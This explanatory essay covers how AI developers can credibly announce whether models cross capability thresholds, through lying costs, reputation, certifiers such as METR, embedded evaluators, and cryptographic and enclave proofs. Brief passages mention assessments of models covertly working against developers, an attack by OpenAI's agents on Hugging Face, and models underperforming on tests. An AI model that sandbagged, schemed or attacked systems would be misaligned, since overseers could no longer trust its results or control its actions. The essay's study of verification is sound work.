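So far, lying has had no direct downside for the sender. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a lying cost that grows with the size of the lie, such as a penalty after a random audit or the effort of faking the evidence. Even with a moderate lying cost, almost all senders exaggerate, and the receiver corrects for it. If everyone overstates by 0.1, a developer that truthfully reports 0.5 will be taken for a 0.4, so it has to exaggerate to be read correctly.

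Weak senders still reveal themselves, because each makes a different claim and the receiver knows how much to subtract. The strongest senders have no room left to exaggerate, so they cluster at the highest claims. A heavier penalty reduces exaggeration and makes this cluster smaller, but if the scale has a top, the cluster never disappears. Readers should therefore be most careful with the highest label on a scale when senders want to look strong.

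#### Liability to investors

A company that misleads investors can be sued, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter it. Suppose a false "yes" earns a developer $3 million and has a one-in-five chance of being discovered. The penalty will deter the developer only if it is more than $15 million.

Liability also depends on the kind of statement. Jiang distinguishes managers' earnings forecasts, which a "safe harbour" rule partly shields from lawsuits, from the reports in which US companies announce specific events. "Our model passed this test in June" resembles an event report, while "our next model will pass it" resembles a forecast. A plaintiff also has to show that the statement was false, which is hard with a threshold as vague as OpenAI's Critical. A coarse statement such as "at least 60% on this named test" reveals little, but it is precise enough that a court could decide whether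 it was true.

Investor lawsuits mostly punish overstatement, because the typical complaint comes from someone who paid too much for shares, but they can punish understatement too. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 US Supreme Court case, shareholders sued because they had sold their shares after the company falsely denied that it was in merger talks. Falsely denying a valuable capability could harm shareholders who sell in the same way, and falsely denying a dangerous one could harm investors who buy and later bear the cost of an accident.

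A company takes less legal risk by staying silent than by making a misleading claim. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab*, that the main US rule against securities fraud covers lies and misleading half-truths but not pure omissions. The law is stricter about share offerings, where a company can be liable for leaving required facts out of a prospectus such as Anthropic's. These laws don't make a state's claims more believable, because a state has no shareholders to sue it.

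#### Reputation

A sender that expects to make more statements later has a reason to protect its reputation. Suppose each statement that people believe is worth $1 million to a developer, the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, and a lie now would earn it $3 million. If it makes one statement a year, its reputation is worth $10 million. With an even chance of exposure, a lie would cost it $5 million on average, so it stays honest. If it makes a statement only every three years, its reputation is worth about $3 million and the expected loss is $1.5 million, so lying is profitable. Developers that rarely make statements therefore have the least reputation to lose, and their frequencies are also the hardest to check.

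Some lies are more likely to be exposed than others. Overstatement comes to light when customers use a model and find it disappointing, so concern for reputation does little to discourage boasts about a model that will never be released. Understatement comes to light when someone gets the model to do what the developer said it couldn't. One demonstration refutes the claim, but the developer can say that it tested in good faith and missed something. A developer probably loses less reputation for understatement, unless it repeatedly makes the same supposed mistake.

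Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give reasons to doubt that concern for reputation will make a government keep its promises when the stakes are very high. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. A public promise constrains a government if breaking it would be embarrassing, but the gains from such a lead might far outweigh any embarrassment. Voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and the officials who made the promise may have left office.

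These are promises about future conduct, which are harder to believe than statements about a past test. The argument about stakes still applies, since a state that expects to settle a contest with one successful bluff will not care much about being believed afterwards.

#### Costly action

A sender can also back its words by making a sacrifice, such as delaying a release. This supports its claim only if the sacrifice is worthwhile for an honest sender but not for a liar. Economists call the sacrifice "burning money" when it is equally large for every sender. If all senders also value the receiver's response equally, either all of them burn money or none do. Burning money can separate senders who value the response differently, but only if they can burn enough. Kartik shows in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that as the amount a sender can burn shrinks towards zero, the possible outcomes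 become those of cheap talk, so token sacrifices add very little.

Delaying a release can be poor proof that a model is strong, because a developer with a weak model loses less revenue by waiting. Suppose a strong model would earn $10 million a month and a weak one $4 million. A two-month delay then costs the strong model's developer $20 million and the weak model's developer $8 million. This changes if the strong model is dangerous and its developer would have to pay for the harm. If releasing it early would cause an expected $15 million in damages, the delay costs its developer only $5 million overall. If being believed is worth $6 million, the strong model's developer delays and the weak model's developer, which would still lose $8 million, does not.

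How much OpenAI's delay of Astra proves therefore depends partly on how much of the potential harm OpenAI would have had to pay for. It also depends on whether the company had other reasons to wait, since a company loses almost nothing by delaying an unfinished model.

A delay discourages a false "yes" but not a false "no". A developer that wants people to believe its model is below a dangerous threshold would have to take a different risk, for instance by releasing the model widely with few restrictions and accepting liability for what happens. A developer that knew its model was dangerous would expect to lose much more by doing this than one whose model was harmless. The release also lets outsiders test the claim, but if the claim is false, they already have the dangerous model.

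## Using an outside certifier

A certifier, an outside party that examines the model and announces a result, can test a developer's claim without a public release. The receiver then has to trust the certifier, so it matters what the certifier wants and what the developer lets it see and publish.

Certifiers often know much more than they publish. Underwriters Laboratory and similar bodies award pass/fail labels and typically keep the exact test results confidential (Harbaugh and Rasmusen 2018, *Coarse Grades*). In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives exact figures. Economists explain this coarseness in several ways and disagree about whether the public is worse off for it.

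### A certifier that wants to make money

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that sets a fee and commits to a disclosure rule. Sellers, who know their own quality, then decide whether to pay. In a broad class of cases, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

The earlier example shows why. A model is weak, middling or strong, and is worth nothing, $6 million or $9 million to an agency. Suppose the agency assumes that any uncertified model is weak. If the certifier publishes exact levels, it can charge at most $6 million and still attract the middling developer, which leaves the strong developer with $3 million. If it publishes only "at least middling", the agency pays $7.5 million for either model, and the certifier can take nearly all of that from both developers. Averaged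 over the three levels, the certifier's revenue rises from $4 million to nearly $5 million, the average value of the models.

In this example the certifier could earn just as much by charging $5 million and certifying anyone who pays. But if a weak model would harm the agency, the certifier earns more with the minimum standard, because the extra fees from certifying weak models would not make up for the lower price of a certificate.

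Competition undermines the arrangement. If a second certifier offers to disclose exact results for $1 million, the strong developer switches to it and keeps $8 million. The agency then knows that the first certifier's remaining customer is middling. Lizzeri shows that such competition can lead to full disclosure.

AI evaluation doesn't work like this market. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator in this position has no fee to increase by hiding results, but it needs access, and the developer decides how much to give.

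Competition between evaluators may also lead to less disclosure. In Lizzeri's model, a seller with a good product picks the more revealing certifier because it wants buyers to know the product's quality. A developer that worries about rivals or safety duties may instead prefer whichever evaluator reveals least.

### Coarse grades that attract more applicants

In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, the certifier doesn't seek profit and wants only to inform the public as much as possible. It still informs the public more by using coarse grades, because certification is voluntary and costs the applicant something.

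Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sellers know their own quality, and applying costs the equivalent of 0.4. If the certifier gives exact grades, only sellers above 0.8 apply. A seller at 0.7 would keep 0.3 after the cost, but would get 0.4, the average quality of silent sellers, by not applying. The public therefore learns the exact quality of the top fifth, and only that the rest are below 0.8.

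Suppose the certifier still gives exact grades above 0.8 but gives everyone from 0.4 to 0.8 the same "pass". Quality in that band averages 0.6, so a seller who passes is left with 0.2 after the cost of 0.4. Sellers below 0.4 stay silent and also average 0.2, so applying is just worthwhile for a seller at 0.4. As a result, 60% of sellers apply instead of 20%.

The next table shows how much each scheme reduces the public's squared error at different costs. The last column is for the scheme just described, with the band adjusted to the cost.

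| Cost of applying | Exact grades only | Pass/fail with the mark at 0.5 | Exact grades above a "pass" band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 75% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 75% | 75% |

When applying costs little, a pass/fail label wastes information. At a cost of 0.5, nobody would apply for an exact grade, and the "pass" band reaches the top of the scale, so the last two schemes become the same. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the best coarse scheme informs the public better than exact grading, and that pass/fail is sometimes the best scheme.

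Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model is the closest to AI evaluation, where developers mostly let outsiders in by choice. The main drawback for developers is probably the risk to their secrets, and a coarser report also reduces that risk, which strengthens the case for one. But the certifier in the model sees everything and fixes its grades before anyone applies. If a developer can decide what to remove after reading the results, readers can't know what range a vague statement covers.

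Grades may also change what sellers make. In *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), Albano and Lizzeri let the seller choose its product's quality and find that a certifier strengthens the incentive to make good products, though quality stays below what it would be with fully informed buyers. With a threshold for dangerous abilities, the same incentive might lead a developer to keep its model just below the threshold, or to make it appear to be below.

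### Tests whose results can disappear

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who doesn't know its own quality. The seller can pay for a test, choose which test to take, and keep the result to itself. As in Dye's model, silence could mean either a bad result or no result.

Suppose a model's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and half of all tests produce nothing usable. The agency values a silent developer at the average capability of models whose tests were inconclusive and models that failed. If everyone uses a pass mark of 0.6, this average is 0.425. A developer then gains by secretly switching to an easier test with a pass mark of 0.425, because it only wants to hide a capability below the value the agency assigns to silence.

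The pass mark settles at about 0.41, where it equals the value of silence. No other pass mark can give silence a lower value, so DeMarzo and colleagues call their result the minimum principle. An exact score would earn the developer no more on average than a pass on this test. If detailed tests cost even slightly more than pass/fail tests, pass/fail tests displace them.

The pass mark set by the market is too low to serve the public best. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a planner could raise it to give buyers better information and reduce spending on tests. A monopoly certifier also sets a higher mark than the market does, but it does so to increase its revenue, and fewer sellers take the test.

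The model fits an AI evaluation better when outsiders don't know that the evaluation took place. If a developer announces the evaluator, the subject and the report date before work starts, it can't later hide the result and pretend that there isn't one. If the evaluator needs permission to publish and nobody knows that it was hired, the developer can do this, just as the seller in the model can.

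### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results on 5 November, and they are a good test of what a certifier can add when most of its evidence stays secret.

METR saw far more than a developer would normally publish. Its list of what it saw, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a few requests for data. The report refers to three of the unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to The Indian Express,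 METR understood that these were not Anthropic's internal code names.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

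METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It estimated, again with much uncertainty, that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI. In informal polls, staff using the newest model had said they worked 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company.

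Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR, which had access to newer models that were still internal, reported a higher figure because it included them, as Infobae explains in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening on uncutnews.ch, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

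Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. METR wrote that the public now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

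Anthropic thus made roughly the trade that Harbaugh and Rasmusen describe, participating in exchange for less detailed publication. Without the right to redact, it might have refused METR's request or shown METR less. But it chose the redactions after seeing the report, so the public got the level of detail that suited Anthropic once it knew the findings.

The published conclusions still gave rivals some information. METR reported no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though it lacked confidence in this finding. A rival deciding whether to automate its own research learns that a leading laboratory has not visibly stalled. It doesn't learn how Anthropic got so far, which would probably be more valuable.

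### What 1.9 adds to a "yes"

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who commented on her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it, based on her reading of the report and the policy. McCandlish promised a separate report with the company's own view of where it stood. METR therefore published a number before Anthropic had said whether it had crossed the threshold.

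The number lets each reader apply their own threshold. If we treat the interval as a rough guide to what to believe, there is about a 97% chance that the true figure is above 1.5 and perhaps a 40% chance that it is above 2. A developer whose threshold is 1.5 should announce a "yes", but one whose threshold is 2 couldn't honestly give either answer with confidence. If the second developer said only "no", its audience might not realise that the odds were close to even.

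Publishing a number also requires specifying what it measures. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's 1.9 instead compares the present with the past. If AI caused 80% of that increase, progress without AI's contribution would be at about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be making it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. By this rough calculation, both statements could be true.

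After comparing the public version of the August report with a private one and other internal data, METR nevertheless concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider who had read only the public version could not have discovered this.

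The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement in messier work, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. Progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wider, presumably because it allows for such doubts. To check whether it is wide enough, a reader would need the evidence that Anthropic removed.

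### Evaluators inside the company

By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. McCandlish described METR's acceleration study as separate from this commitment, and the rules for embedded evaluators differ from those METR worked under for the study.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story from 15 October, describes Anthropic's three tiers for outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge publicly. Third-tier evaluators also get access similar to an employee's.

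Six METR staff were in the third tier, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings and could demand only narrowly defined redactions. It had more control in the acceleration study, where it could remove anything that was not already public.

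OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their first assessments cover alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) and safeguards, so none certifies that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A capability certifier would face many of the same questions about access and publication.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
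| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | A second assessment, of monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, examined through the models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

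OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope before work begins. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for. OpenAI acknowledged that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and saved versions of models.

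Apollo published the most complete rules on disputes, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees told it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

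Making refusals public restores some of the pressure that drives unravelling. A reader who learns that OpenAI would not attest to a fact can hold that against the company. The pressure is weaker than in the basic model, though, because the reader can't tell whether the fact is false or is true but useful to a competitor.

Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve with redaction rules. Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, which led Mowshowitz to compare it to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts somewhat in Goodfire's favour, but it is awkward for a firm to provide an independent assessment of a company that might buy it.

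### Withholding the model's name

A certifier can also publish detailed results without revealing whose they are. In May 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published test results for five leading models identified only by colour. In November and December that year, it and its US counterpart published evaluations of two named models, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

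Anonymous results are useful to a government that wants to know what the best models can do, and they avoid publicly ranking the developers. They give a customer little help in choosing between developers. Suppose five developers each submit one model anonymously, and two of the models pass a threshold. Outsiders with no earlier information can only assign each developer a 40% chance of having passed.

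Anonymous results can reveal more to the developers in the group than to the public. A developer that recognises its own scores among the passes knows that only one of the other four passed, so it puts each rival's chance of having passed at 25%.

METR generally names the models it evaluates and states whether their developers took part. The three evaluations it lists as having no company involvement all cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. METR evaluated closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in partnership with those companies. An evaluator needs the developer's consent to see anything unreleased, but not to test an open model.

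### Capture and selective access

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the developer doesn't pay it. A pass mark makes small favours more valuable to the developer. With the mark at 0.4, if the evaluator generously passes a system at 0.39, the receiver expects a capability of 0.7 instead of 0.2. If the evaluator published exact scores, rounding up to 0.4 would gain the developer only 0.01.

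A common reply is that certifiers protect their reputations because they want to be believed next time. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a law article on certification, observes that legal scholars usually take this for granted but, outside credit ratings, have given little attention to how such markets operate. The argument may be stronger for METR than for a certifier that depends on fees. METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months in its *Updates*, so losing one developer's goodwill would not bankrupt it, though it could still lose the access that makes its work distinctive.

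METR's record is better evidence, because its published findings show that it does not simply approve whatever it receives. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026 and wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since. It criticized the August report more harshly.

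The acceleration estimate is less clearly unfavourable to Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a doubling in its pace of progress as much as safety researchers fear it. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. The estimate would be stronger evidence of METR's independence if Anthropic had wanted a different number.

Critics worry more about selective access than about outright bias. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Mowshowitz adds that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages,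 and that none of the four is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. An assessor can test a selected training run flawlessly and still miss a problem in another run.

Time limits have a similar effect. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

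Defenders reply that partial access is still much better than none, and that companies will allow more as they learn to trust the process. Mowshowitz takes this view of the OpenAI programme but maintains that the programme falls short of the promise. METR's history offers some support for this view. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR their most capable internal models and approved which private information it could disclose. By October, METR had staff inside Anthropic and a right to publicly contest redactions.

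An evaluator can also tell readers what the developer would not let it publish. METR published a table showing which important evidence Anthropic's redactions allowed it to discuss and which they didn't. This guards against false confidence but doesn't show whether the withheld evidence would strengthen or weaken the published case. Mowshowitz took the redactions to imply that the full case for acceleration was stronger than the published one. METR was more cautious. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

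Letting someone else choose the evaluator would address part of the problem. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body meant to be independent of the company's investors, can request an outside review of its risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A second reader could also check the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators the evidence without revealing it to every rival. The legislators would have to keep it secret and would need enough technical help to judge whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

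## Proving a yes-or-no answer without showing the test

A human certifier has to see the evidence, and everyone else has to trust the certifier's judgement. A machine could do part of this job by running the test, outputting only whether the model passed, and erasing the rest. Both sides would still have to accept the same machine, because the model's owner must be sure that only the answer gets out and the receiver must be sure that the answer is true.

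Computer scientists study a version of this task called the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their fortunes. If we replace one fortune with a test score and the other with a pass mark, the answer is a threshold announcement. Long before AI developers did, nuclear inspectors tried to build a machine that could give this kind of answer without revealing the data behind it.

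### Measuring plutonium behind a barrier

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for inspecting plutonium from weapons programmes. The IAEA had to reach credible, independent conclusions, while each state had to keep inspectors from learning anything about how its weapons were designed or made. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the parties first looked for a measurement that could not pick up classified information. They found none, so they agreed to take sensitive measurements and hide them behind an "information barrier".

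*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a planned device that would tell an inspector only whether an item passed three tests. The item had to contain plutonium, have a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 (as in weapons material), and contain more than an agreed mass of plutonium.

A neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector measure the item. Simple computers calculate the ratio and the mass, compare them with the thresholds and send a yes or no to the display. The computers have no hard drives, run software that nobody can rewrite, and hold the measurements in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Shielding blocks stray signals, and a "data barrier" at each connection lets only permitted signals through, and only in one direction. If anyone breaks into the device during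 a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the data.

The parties never fully solved the problem of trusting the device. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston distinguish certification, in which the owner checks that the device leaks nothing, from authentication, in which the inspector checks that it works as designed. These two aims conflict. The inspector would like to try the device on a sample that resembles the real items, but measuring such a sample would reveal secrets. The inspector would also like detailed error messages, but the owner sees each one as a possible leak. Two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secret mode, where the builders had no diagnostics to help find them. The device would also probably stay with the owner between inspections,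 giving the owner chances to tamper with it.

In an open mode, the inspector can look at the raw data from an unclassified sample. The measuring equipment receives no signal showing which mode is on, so an owner would find it hard to rig the equipment to misbehave only on secret items.

The mass threshold was also a problem. The parties had not agreed on one by 2001 and expected it to depend on the stockpile. Glaser and colleagues point out that once the owner knows the thresholds, it knows exactly how much it could remove without detection. If each item contains 3 kg of plutonium and the threshold is 2 kg, the owner could take almost a kilogram from each and still pass. A threshold of 2.9 kg would prevent this, but if both sides had chosen it to fit the stockpile, the inspector could infer from it roughly how much each item contains.

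The initiative ended as politics changed in both countries. Scientists kept working on the device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

### Checking a match without measuring it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the idea to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Glaser and colleagues use an example with marbles to explain it.

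Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If the buckets in each pair match, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but since Bob doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets, he learns almost nothing about that number. If Alice rigs one pair to hide a difference, there is only a one in ten chance that Bob leaves that pair uncounted. If they repeat the whole process three times, her chance of getting away with it every time is one in a thousand.

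The warhead version of this test uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons sent through a warhead would produce an image that reveals its design. In the method Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe, the owner prevents this by secretly preloading two sets of detectors with the negative of the expected image. The inspector randomly chooses which set to use on a trusted reference warhead and which to use on the warhead under inspection. If the warheads match, the image and the negative add up to the same blank picture on both sets. If the owner presents a fake and rigs one set to suit it, there is an even chance that the inspector will use that set on the genuine warhead and expose the fraud. A fake survives five rounds about 3% of the time.

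The inspector can look at everything the detectors record, so this method depends much less on an information barrier. In the original simulations, it detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston's version in Nature, reports that such tests can tell items apart well while revealing "zero information". Philippe and colleagues later compared real objects this way, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

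But the protocol shows only that two objects match. The inspector still needs another way to establish that the reference warhead is genuine, and can't tell from a match whether either object passes a threshold.

### Proving a score with mathematics

An AI model is a file of numbers, so cryptographers can prove statements about it directly. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, do this in four steps:

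1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights. This is a short code that changes if any weight changes, but nobody can work out the weights from it. It ties the developer to one model.
2. The developer runs the model on the test as usual and records the questions and answers.
3. For each answer, the developer computes a proof that a model with this hash produced it.
4. A final proof checks all the others and adds up the score, so the developer can publish the score without the answers.

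The last step could also compare the score with a pass mark and release only a "yes". Anyone can then check the proof without having the model, although the proof still reveals the model's general type.

The main obstacle has been the computing time and storage that proofs require. South and colleagues' language model had only 250,000 parameters, yet each token (a word or part of one) took 46 minutes to prove and needed a 219-gigabyte key. Newer systems are far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives timings for one called zkLLM, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a system for open models and describes FlashProve, a recent system from Anthropic. The systems ran on different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

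| System | Model size, parameters | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one inference | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes for 512 tokens, after about half an hour of setup | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 1.5 minutes for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

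At FlashProve's speed, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each 1,024 tokens long, would take about two and a half hours to prove on one graphics processor. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of the model's output per proof, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. A test in which the model spends hours breaking into a computer system would be much harder to prove, because the proof would have to cover the system as well as the model. South and colleagues note that even proving that secret code written by a model runs correctly is much harder than proving a multiple-choice answer.

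Some methods are faster partly because their proofs reveal information about the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model alone and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A developer that needed one proof per question would produce that many in 20 tests of 1,000 questions. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a much faster method that checks only a sample of the calculation, but its proofs include some of the weights.

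Sable and FlashProve also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while the original scored 83.2%. If the pass mark were 82.5%, the original would pass, but the developer could prove only a "no".

### Secure hardware that signs the result

Secure hardware is cheaper and works more like the information barrier. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's operator can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software the enclave is running, and its manufacturer vouches for the signature.

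Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to test a model. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The enclave starts up and sends out a signed hash of its software, which the auditor and the developer check against the hash they expect. The auditor then sends in the test and the developer sends in the model, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall result, and signs a statement linking that result to hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same hash, so the developer can't pass the audit with one model and sell another.

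Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor without an enclave, and was about 100 times slower. Graphics processors with built-in enclaves remove most of this penalty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero for one with 70 billion. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described such enclaves as limited to one graphics processor. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that also encrypts the links between processors, which allows larger models.

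Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report what they believe is the first such test of a company's closed, frontier-class model on another organisation's secret questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on questions that no model had seen. Google didn't see the questions, and the evaluator, a nonprofit called AVERI, didn't see the weights. Legal agreements and code review were the biggest bottleneck, rather than computing power. AVERI's staff read and graded the model's answers, so they learned far more than a yes or no. Software inside the enclave could instead grade the answers and release only the yes or no.

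AVERI still had to trust Google in this test. It could not inspect some of Google's proprietary code, and Google both ran the cloud service and signed the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would normally have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to cheat. That is less reassuring when the cloud provider also owns the model. Inspectors have a similar reason to worry when a device stays with the warhead's owner.

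Running the same audit on several kinds of hardware makes the result harder to forge, but Schnabl and colleagues warn that a single broken enclave can leak the secrets. Suppose there are three kinds, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised, which a forgery would require, is one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised, which is enough for a leak, rises to 14%. A government may also doubt a signature that depends on a rival country's chipmaker, so between states a mathematical proof may be worth the extra computation.

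### What a valid proof leaves open

South and colleagues write that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The proof shows that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test, but a threshold announcement usually claims more.

A "yes" is easier to prove than a "no". One passing model proves that the developer has the capability, even if it also has a stronger model in reserve. A "no" for one model doesn't rule out that another of the developer's models would pass. Ruling that out would require accounting for all the developer's large training runs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged in April that enclaves were better suited to small, bounded tests than to this kind of accounting. A "no" may also be wrong because the proof covers only the answers the model gave, and the model may have underperformed or lacked the right tools.

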